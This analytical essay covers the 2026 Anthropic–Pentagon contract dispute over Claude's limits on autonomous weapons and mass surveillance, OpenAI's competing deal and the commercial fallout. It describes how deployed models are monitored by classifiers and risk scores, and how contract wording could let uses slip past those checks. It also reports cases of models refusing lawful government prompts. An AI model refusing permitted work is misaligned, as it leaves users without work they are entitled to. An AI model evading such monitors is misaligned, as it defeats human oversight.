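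Critics have called the term "fully autonomous weapons" imprecise, and Amodei's definition does leave some cases unclear. In the example of the armed drone over a road, Anthropic would clearly allow Claude where an operator approves each attack and forbid it where nobody is watching. The supervisor with forty drones is a harder case. A person is still involved, so the drones may fall outside Amodei's definition, but Directive 3000.09 counts them as autonomous weapons. The contract's phrase, "lethal autonomous warfare", is also unclear. If Claude assigned fifty enemy vehicles to fifty drones, and a separate program flew each drone and released its weapon, an officer could reasonably argue that Claude had only drawn up a plan.

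The term "mass surveillance" is similarly unclear in borderline cases. Scanning the movements of everyone in Ohio would presumably qualify, while investigating twenty Americans who have met a foreign spy is presumably counterintelligence. But the term alone does not establish what an analyst may do with a list of 20,000 people who once called a number in Tehran.

The limits still allowed many lethal uses of Claude. Amodei has said that if Claude was used in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that use would not have crossed them. This follows from the wording. An analyst could ask Claude to search satellite images and intercepted messages for possible targets, and an officer could approve one that turned out to be a school. A human would have been in the loop, as Ramos was in Khowst. The limits did not promise that Claude would play no part in deadly mistakes. Amodei's remark also counts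 against the idea that Anthropic wanted to run military operations, because a company that wanted to do so would be unlikely to leave targeting to its customer.

Only the contract held the Pentagon to the two limits. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each prompt, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. If an officer used Claude to choose targets for unsupervised drones, the company might learn of it from press reports months later, and could then complain or sue. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in which the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government, also describes the limits as "contractual prohibitions".

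This also affects how far readers can rely on some of Anthropic's own statements. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two limits had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. Anthropic could know only what its customers chose to tell it, although Lin found that their feedback on Claude's performance had all been positive.

Training may be an exception to the rule that only the contract mattered, since a developer can train a model to refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. According to Lawfare, the government argued in court that undisclosed guardrails of this kind, serving the company's "private view of morality", could endanger troops. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each model before they put it into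 service, which gives them a chance to find such refusals.

### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for offering AI models to its three million military and civilian personnel. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

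On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers. In his memorandum on AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He wrote that the military must have models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

The order was part of a larger push for speed. Hegseth wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven leading projects would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment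 means getting a model to behave as people intend).

The memorandum did not order anyone to build a fully autonomous weapon. But in it Hegseth set a policy of putting speed ahead of concerns about imperfect alignment, and those concerns were close to the reason Anthropic gave for its weapons limit. The memorandum also made it harder for Michael to grant one company an exception, since every other supplier could ask for the same.

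### The missile question and the emails

The most damaging exchange had already taken place. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical case in which hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could help stop them, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits.

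Michael gave a fuller account on the podcast. He said he first described a swarm of drones approaching a base where a thousand soldiers were asleep, and Anthropic's side thought they could work on that. He said that when he then described a Chinese missile he had two minutes to shoot down, they answered, "call me". According to Michael, twenty people in the room heard this, though he acknowledged that Anthropic later denied it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) also found that the two sides' accounts differed starkly.

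Lin interpreted the remark Michael described as an offer to allow exceptions. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Her reading makes Anthropic look more accommodating than Michael's does, but it doesn't resolve his practical point, because an exception that requires a phone call is useless when the missile is two minutes away. If anyone from Anthropic said "call me", even meaning to help, a soldier had good reason to be alarmed.

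A better contract would have settled the matter in advance by excluding missile defence from the weapons limit. Michael resisted that kind of solution. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes him telling Amodei there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. But the Pentagon's own directive comes close to making that distinction, because it exempts supervised missile defences.

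Amodei fell ill in December and the talks lapsed for some weeks, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic's Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). On 14 January Michael wrote again, hoping to hear a "revised POV". Amodei replied the next day and explained in detail the guardrails he wanted. He said they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. Michael found the guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

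Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces part of a 15 February email in which Amodei said he thought some of the company's intent had got lost in "the back and forth on legal language". He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic was the wrong one. Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, testified that the talks stayed "cordial and amicable" to the end, and Michael did not dispute this in his declarations.

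In public, both men were less accommodating. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against democracies' own abuses of AI, and discussed the subject in an interview with the New York Times. Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it "do Department of War things".

### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei and Heck on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said that other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure or that anyone had tampered with it.

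He then gave Anthropic until about five o'clock on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. That law lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence requires.

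Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. They are hard to reconcile as judgments about security, but they fit together reasonably well as bargaining threats because each gave Anthropic a reason not to refuse. An official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

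Reason (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, described part of the Defense Production Act as a "straightforwardly Soviet power". Ball said the Pentagon meant to command a version of Claude that could choose to kill people with no human oversight. His claim goes further than the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", which would have allowed such a version once the Pentagon's own reviewers approved the weapon, but would not have required one.

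The two sides exchanged several drafts in the three days before the deadline. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Amodei said that one Pentagon draft seemed to accept the limits but qualified them with phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate". Such wording would let the Pentagon lift the limits whenever it saw fit, so they would not bind it. Coinlive reports that Amodei, in a memo to his staff, described a late Pentagon proposal to delete a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". If he was right, the dispute had by then narrowed to the part of surveillance that Anthropic cared about most.

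On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it was not walking away from the talks, but that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either limit. Michael recalls that Anthropic told the Pentagon that Thursday, "we're pulling out". In his statement that day, Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude under the two limits and to help with a handover if the Pentagon preferred another company.

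The contract gave Anthropic little commercial reason to yield. It brought in at most an average of $100 million a year, about 1.4 per cent of the company's annual revenue at its October 2025 rate. The threatened designation was a much larger risk because it could affect Anthropic's business with every company that supplied the armed forces. Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and the litigation was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

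The talks continued even then. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". The next day he said on social media that there was no active negotiation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that many people at Anthropic, or advising Amodei, believed a deal had been very close. Both sides had described the dispute as one of principle, but people on both sides thought the right wording could end it.

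### Why Anthropic kept the two limits

Anthropic defended the weapons limit mainly on grounds of reliability. Language models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when they work with little supervision. A person using a chat window can catch an error, but a weapon that nobody is watching may attack a farm tractor by mistake. Amodei added that such weapons could not yet exercise the judgment of trained soldiers. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

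Anthropic's reasons for the surveillance limit were also partly technical, because it thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Amodei's main argument was that Congress wrote the law before AI changed what the government could do with data it obtains lawfully. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently this mattered less, because no agency had enough analysts to read them all. Claude could take the location records of a million phones, match them with browsing histories, and write a page on each owner's church, doctor and politics. Reason quotes Amodei as saying this would "make a mockery of the Fourth Amendment", which protects Americans against unreasonable searches.

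A more reliable Claude would weaken the case for the weapons limit but strengthen the case for the surveillance limit, because a model that makes fewer mistakes can watch more people.

A promise to obey the law did not satisfy Anthropic because it believed the law allowed too much surveillance, and a contract permitting any lawful use would permit that surveillance. Directive 3000.09 also does not rule out fully autonomous weapons.

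The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties organisations with nothing to sell, shared the worry about surveillance. They asked the appeals court to hear them on the importance of Anthropic's advocacy for guardrails and on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect. Their support makes the concern credible, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic also hoped to profit from sharing it. Anthropic's own account of its motives mixes concern with commercial interest to some degree, since the company said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders created it, and a reputation for caution is part of what it sells.

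### Who should decide

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights and can vote them out, but have no such power over Amodei. This argument applies whether or not Anthropic was right about its model. If Anthropic can forbid a use of its software because of its values, another supplier could forbid the use of its software to defend a particular ally, and a third could change its position after its founders sell their shares. Michael compared Claude to an aircraft, saying that Boeing doesn't decide where the Pentagon flies the planes it buys.

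Another part of the argument is that the country already has a way to set limits. Congress passes statutes, courts enforce the Constitution, and the law of war applies to an attack regardless of what software helped plan it. If surveillance law is out of date, Congress can amend it. On this view, a company that fills the gap itself is making rules for the government without having to persuade any legislators.

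There is also a practical objection, which is that suppliers' limits could be hard to work with during operations. CDR Salamander, a pseudonymous military blogger, recalls planning operations in Kabul around the conditions that allied governments placed on their troops. A district might have 2,500 allied soldiers, only 100 of whom could be used for combat. Contract terms could limit the use of software in a similar way. An officer at a command post might have four models from four suppliers, each with its own restrictions, and might not know which of them ran inside a contractor's planning tool. The officer could ask a lawyer if there were an hour to spare, but there might be no time during an attack.

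As a warning, Michael cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, questioned the use of the company's technology in a military operation. The court record contains no explanation of the concern, and Michael named no step that Anthropic took to stop the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The incident does little to justify calling the company an enemy, but commanders understandably dislike such questions from a supplier they depend on. Michael said the Pentagon was "single-threaded" on Anthropic, meaning it had no second supplier ready.

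Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that it was entitled to choose a contractor closer to its views. He argued that a company may decide what it sells. It needs no democratic mandate for that, any more than an engineer needs one to turn down a job. The limits applied only to Claude, so the Pentagon remained free to build autonomous weapons with other software. In her March ruling, Lin noted that everyone agreed the Pentagon could stop using Claude and look elsewhere. She said the question of who should decide which uses were safe was one of public policy and "not for this Court to answer".

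"Veto" is therefore too strong a word for a term that the customer can escape by changing suppliers, though it becomes more accurate the longer the change takes. Michael described Claude as "deeply embedded" in the department, and the military was using it extensively in the war with Iran. Amodei offered to keep supplying it for as long as the Pentagon needed, which would have prevented a sudden loss, but the limits would have applied in the meantime.

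The aircraft comparison works better against Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons than against its limit on surveillance. Manufacturers tell air forces what their aircraft cannot safely do, but they leave the decision to the pilot. By that standard, Anthropic should have told the Pentagon that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and then let the generals decide whether to take the risk. Amodei answered that Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. His answer is somewhat persuasive, since the driver of the farm tractor never agreed to the risk. Still, it is an argument for refusing to sell Claude for that purpose, and the Pentagon may reasonably want a supplier that does not refuse. The comparison hardly applies to surveillance, because Anthropic mainly feared that Claude would be effective at it.

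### A term for one company or a rule for all

On the first of the four tests, Anthropic was seeking a contract term that applied only to itself. Amodei and Michael were drafting language about Claude, and nothing in Lin's account of the emails suggests that Anthropic asked the Pentagon to impose the limits on OpenAI, Google or xAI. Anthropic's repeated offer to leave is further evidence of this, because if the Pentagon had accepted, a rival without the limits could have taken the work.

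Amodei's January essay is a partial exception. In it he argued for firm limits on what democratic governments do with AI, whichever company supplies it, and his complaint about surveillance law is most naturally read as a request for Congress to change that law. A statute would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so the request would need a separate assessment.

It was the Pentagon that sought a rule for every supplier. Hegseth's memorandum covered every AI contract, and Michael told a podcast that he wanted to give all suppliers "the same exact terms" because he needed more than one of them, Fortune (2026) reported. A large buyer has good reasons to standardise its contracts, but a uniform term also favours companies that don't object to it and prevents a more cautious one from competing for the work on its own terms. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed.

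Corrosive capture, through the loosening of safeguards, is therefore possible on the Pentagon's side of the negotiation. The Next Web notes that Michael's financial disclosures showed stock in xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals. The shareholding creates a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that xAI or its shareholders shaped the policy. Hegseth gave the order for "any lawful use", and Michael was still trying to reach an agreement with Anthropic in March.

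Michael has also made a charge of capture in the ordinary sense. On the podcast he said that one "chosen" company, clearly meaning Anthropic, had helped the Biden administration write its executive order on AI. He said the order regulated developers who used more than a set amount of computing, and that the administration had "anointed" the company as a winner. He offered no evidence there of what Anthropic had contributed. If he could show that Anthropic drafted the threshold to burden its competitors, that would be a serious case of capture, but it would concern the executive order and not the clause in Anthropic's own contract, which would still place no burden on anyone else.

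During the talks, Michael mostly accused Anthropic of assuming too much authority, rather than of regulatory capture. Fortune (2026) reports that he called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" and accused the company of trying to "impose on Americans their corporate laws" through Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have. Facts about profit cannot settle that accusation.

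The two objections can call for opposite remedies. If Congress wrote Anthropic's limits into law, the Pentagon's complaint about a private veto would no longer apply, because elected officials would have made the decision. The law would also bind every other developer, and only then would critics have a rule whose effect on Anthropic's competitors they could measure.

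## Rival companies' contracts and the commercial results

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It agreed to allow any lawful use, the term Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified work, and Anthropic was not among them. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew severalfold that year, so the refusal may have cost it little, or even helped it.

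### What OpenAI signed

Sam Altman announced the deal late that Friday. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026), he said it reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibit domestic mass surveillance and call for "human responsibility for the use of force", even when the weapon is autonomous. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control. Even a fully autonomous weapon could meet it, because a commander who launches an unsupervised drone is responsible for whatever it hits.

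The next day, OpenAI published some of the contract's wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and listed three "red lines". The Pentagon could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

OpenAI said it would also protect these red lines by technical means. Its models would run only in the cloud, on servers in data centres, and never on "edge devices" such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI would keep control of its "safety stack", the protective software around the model, which includes small models called classifiers that monitor the larger one and can block some of what it does. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". Here, that means OpenAI's staff monitor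 and improve the system but do not approve attacks.

The contract papers that Biddle obtained partly confirm this account. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the regional headquarters for US operations. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's most important claim.

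### The two companies' terms compared

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Wide military use, subject to Anthropic's usage policy | "All lawful purposes" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with bought personal data |
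| Other decisions | No separate limit in the dispute | No high-stakes decisions for which the same laws and policies require a human's approval |
| Enforcement | The contract | The contract, cloud-only use, OpenAI's own safety software and cleared staff |

As Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* explains, the main difference is that Anthropic wanted to ban certain uses even if they were legal, while OpenAI's limits largely follow the law.

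OpenAI's red line rules out directing autonomous weapons at all, but the clause in its contract prohibits this only where a law or policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch. If senior officials had approved a drone that hunts tanks unsupervised, no policy would require a human to control it after launch, and the clause would not stop an OpenAI model from choosing its targets.

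OpenAI's second barrier is that its models may run only in the cloud. OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the contract does not allow. Cloud-only use does make such weapons less practical, because an enemy can jam a drone's radio link and cut it off from the data centre, but it does not rule them out. A drone with a working satellite connection could send pictures to a server and receive a target in return, and a model in a data centre could assign targets to fifty drones before they took off.

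OpenAI also says its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. The published text is less clear. It gives a date for the directive on autonomous weapons only in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control mentions "Department policy" with no date. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract locks in the 2023 directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons once officials approve them.

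OpenAI's first wording on surveillance was weak. A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring permits monitoring under almost any constraint, and the clause added "as consistent with these authorities", which leaves the limits to existing law. Amodei objected that existing law lets agencies buy Americans' data without a warrant. When an X user asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, an OpenAI official replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept (2026) called the reply false, at least by the Pentagon's own account, and cited a declassified intelligence report from 2022.

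The amendment of 2 March fixed much of this. It bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through personal data the Pentagon has bought. Unlike Anthropic's limit, which covers only mass surveillance, it also protects individual Americans. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services.

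Two weaknesses remain. The first is the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An analyst could buy the location records of a million phones to look for foreign agents and, even if nearly all the phones belonged to Americans, say that the Americans were never the target. The second is that organisations other than intelligence agencies also analyse data. US law distinguishes military activities from intelligence activities, but Fortune (2026) reported that legal scholars find the line increasingly blurred, and that both kinds of activity can involve analysing bought data.

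The amendment is awkward for the Pentagon as well. By Amodei's account, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic days earlier to delete a clause about acquiring and analysing data in bulk. Yet it gave OpenAI a clause on bought data within three days of signing their contract. The Pentagon may have found OpenAI's wording easier to accept because it depends on intent, or it may have trusted OpenAI more. Either way, it was willing to write a supplier's concern about surveillance into a contract.

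### Refusals and OpenAI's control of its software

If OpenAI has described its safeguards accurately, it has more practical power over its model than Anthropic had over Claude. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, whereas OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers. An officer planning a missile defence could type a lawful request that a classifier wrongly flags as forbidden, and be refused with no time to argue. Emil Michael had objected to this sort of dependence when he thought Anthropic was proposing a phone call.

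The Pentagon does appear to have worried about refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of the contract with the same version number. OpenAI says the first document was a draft, that it rejected the language, and that the final agreement leaves it out. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that this document was the signed contract, but hours later said to disregard the confirmation.

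OpenAI's denial may well be true, since agencies do release the wrong papers. But OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed the phrase, so there is little doubt about what the Pentagon wanted. The section that the government blacked out probably determines whether OpenAI can refuse the military anything during an operation.

### "Safety theater"

Amodei criticised OpenAI's deal in a 1,600-word memo to more than 2,000 employees on the day of the announcement. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* reports that he called the deal "80% safety theater" and accused the Trump administration of punishing Anthropic for a lack of political loyalty. TechRadar reports that he also called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and thought the company cared more about "placating employees" than about preventing misuse. The memo leaked to The Information, a technology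 news site, and drew criticism from several people who had sympathised with Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March that Amodei had apologised.

OpenAI had already said publicly that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It also wrote that other developers had reduced or removed their models' safeguards for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

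The criticism of Anthropic has some merit, since the company had no way of its own to detect an officer breaking the two limits, while OpenAI claims to have one. Amodei had the stronger argument about the contract's wording, especially the version OpenAI first published, and the amendment three days after signing suggests that OpenAI knew this. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed".

Amodei's claim about motive is harder to support. He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, and nothing he is reported to have written shows what OpenAI's leaders intended. Rozenshtein, a legal scholar quoted by The Intercept, considered two possibilities. OpenAI might know that its red lines are "fake" and want them for public relations, or it might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. In the second case nobody at OpenAI has lied, but the two sides will discover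 what the contract allows only when a dispute arises over a particular use.

OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI developer and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. A company that wanted to shut out its rival would have had little reason to make either request. But both requests also suited OpenAI, because other developers would be signing terms it had written.

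### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX (which by then included Musk's xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Two months earlier Michael had complained of having no second supplier ready. He now had several to choose from, which weakens the argument that one company's terms could hold up the military.

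Much less is known about these agreements than about OpenAI's. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon in July that it had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (Senator Warren's office, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, 2026). The Google and xAI documents that Biddle has seen contain no oversight section like OpenAI's. The government had not yet handed over the two companies' contracts for classified work, so the missing section does not show that they accepted fewer safeguards.

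The companies' unclassified business grew too. Google's Gemini was the first model on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. On 31 August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). OpenAI's product had first gone through months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026), and it has since said that it no longer uses the company's products.

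The original agreements of July 2025 gave the four suppliers, including Anthropic, influence as well as money. All four agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI and to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Biddle that letting companies report on the risks of their own products was a conflict of interest. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says industry leaders are increasingly involved in acquiring, testing and overseeing military technology in which they have a financial stake. In March OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of its officials, AI developers and cloud companies to discuss new capabilities and privacy.

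Arrangements like these are a more plausible route to capture than a refusal to sell. If companies advising the Pentagon tell it that its safeguards are too slow, and it drops those safeguards, the companies will sell more. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the Pentagon does need technical advice from people who build the models. Still, Anthropic's refusal reduced its access to these discussions while its rivals kept theirs.

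### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's direct loss was small. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, so Anthropic gave up at most $100 million a year. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so the contract would have supplied about 0.3 per cent of its revenue in that period.

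A bigger concern was that customers might leave because of the designation. Anthropic's lawsuits depended partly on showing harm, which Judge Lin found in March that the company was suffering. In a brief supporting Anthropic, four trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen" across the industry. But on 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) assured customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected, since the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Microsoft and Google said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence work, according to Inc.'s *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026).

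Anthropic had reason to stress to a judge that the harm was serious, and to assure customers, such as a bank choosing an AI supplier, that it was not. Both statements could be true if a small share of customers accounted for most of the damage, but neither is a neutral estimate.

1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., also abandoned an investment in Anthropic worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. Anthropic still raised $65 billion in a single funding round a few months later.

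When Anthropic published its prospectus for going public in October, it told investors that the fight with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits ended. It said customers might delay or abandon purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). These warnings are a poor guide to how likely the harm is, because companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue them for failing to disclose them. Anthropic's risk section ran to about 94 pages and included human extinction.

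The prospectus also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, which had almost nothing to do with the dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that Anthropic had issued notes convertible into shares, and that accounting rules made it record a loss on them when its shares rose in value. The business itself generated $3.9 billion in cash over the half-year.

### What Anthropic may have gained

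Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by around the start of June, Particle News reports. Its May funding round valued the company at $965 billion (GovCon Wire, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*, 2026). Someone who suspects Anthropic of using safety as marketing could point out that this growth came just after its well-known refusal.

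The growth had started earlier, though. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* puts annualised revenue at roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025, so revenue had already risen by more than half by February, before most customers had heard of the two limits. Growth sped up in the spring, but Anthropic was also releasing stronger models that its customers had practical reasons to buy.

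Those customers are mostly businesses, which PitchBook (2026) put at 80 per cent of revenue, with more than 1,000 paying over $1 million a year. According to the trade associations' brief, such companies use Claude to write code, test the security of their products and search for vulnerabilities. A software company spending $2 million a year on this presumably cares a good deal about how well the code works. Some consumers may have switched to Claude because they admired the company's stand, but even a rush of them would affect only the smaller part of its income.

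Anthropic's revenue rose 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, by Mowshowitz's figures. Working back, revenue was about $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first, so it had more than doubled between those two. Growth slowed in the third quarter even though the company was still fighting the Pentagon over the summer and won a ruling against it, which should have kept its reputation for principle intact. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to disappointing Anthropic models, an impressive new one from OpenAI and possibly the season.

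That suggests model quality matters much more to sales than the dispute does, but it can't show that the dispute had no effect. By July annualised revenue was above $65 billion. If admiration for the refusal had added one per cent to that, the gain would have been $650 million a year, more than six times what the Pentagon might have paid. Revenue was changing too fast for anyone to detect a gain of one per cent, or an equal loss from nervous customers.

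Reputation might matter more for recruitment, since a few exceptional researchers can be worth more to an AI developer than a $100 million contract. In his remark about "placating employees", Amodei assumed that OpenAI's staff cared about what their employer had signed. But people also change jobs for pay, colleagues and computing power, and Anthropic's soaring valuation made it attractive for reasons unrelated to weapons.

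The second test is whether Anthropic gained relative to its competitors. It clearly lost ground to them in military sales and may have gained some elsewhere. The overall result would be hard to settle even with a full set of accounts. Weiss Ratings notes that Anthropic has counted some sales through cloud partners before deducting the partners' share, while its peers have deducted it, which makes Anthropic's sales look larger by comparison.

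### The briefs from industry and rivals' employees

Not all of Anthropic's competitors welcomed its punishment. On 22 April, TechNet and three other trade associations filed the *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asked the D.C. Circuit to set the designation aside. The other three were the Computer & Communications Industry Association, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents AI developers among others.

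Much of their case was about cost. They wrote that Claude is hard to remove because companies have used it to write code throughout their products and often cannot tell which lines it produced. Even if it had never sold Claude to anyone, a contractor that makes logistics software for the army would have to ask whether Claude had helped with "anything we do to perform this contract", and might have to rebuild parts of the product if it had.

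The associations also worried about precedent. For more than thirty years Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, which normally means accepting ordinary commercial terms. The associations argued that if the Pentagon could turn a dispute over those terms into a national security finding, technology companies would have to reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. This partly answers Michael's point that Boeing does not tell the Pentagon where to fly, because the government often does buy software on the seller's conditions. It is also free to buy from someone else, which the associations did not dispute.

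Rivals therefore had something to lose whichever side won. If the government prevailed, OpenAI and Google would keep Anthropic's share of Pentagon work but could face the same treatment the next time they objected to a clause. Google would also be hurt as a seller of Claude through its cloud business. If Anthropic prevailed, they might have to compete with Claude for military contracts again. The contracts were small for companies of this size but the precedent was important, so supporting Anthropic made commercial sense. The associations' brief is good evidence that the designation harmed others, but it has little bearing on whether Anthropic was right about autonomous weapons, because a supplier could want to protect its own contract terms while thinking Anthropic's foolish.

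Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief for Anthropic. Their support is more telling because their employers were taking over the work Anthropic had lost. People who build competing models are well placed to judge whether the concern about reliability is genuine, and they had less to gain than Anthropic from saying that it is. They may still have had a personal interest in protecting their freedom to criticise. When Lin ruled for Anthropic in March, she noted that outside briefs had described a chilling effect on open discussion of AI safety.

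### Refusal as a commercial strategy

A company can profit from turning down a customer. Any company can promise to be careful, so the promise alone gives a hospital or a bank little reason to choose it as a supplier. Giving up a government contract makes the promise more believable, because a company that was only pretending would have been tempted to take the money. The lost $200 million could therefore earn the company trust that it could not have bought through advertising.

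But refusing could have cost Anthropic much more than that. On 27 February Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing capacity. If the government had enforced his words literally, Anthropic could have lost the computers it uses to train and run Claude. Its lawyers may have told it that no court would allow this. Even so, a company interested only in profit would hardly have taken that risk to improve its reputation when it could have signed an agreement like OpenAI's and advertised its safeguards, as OpenAI did.

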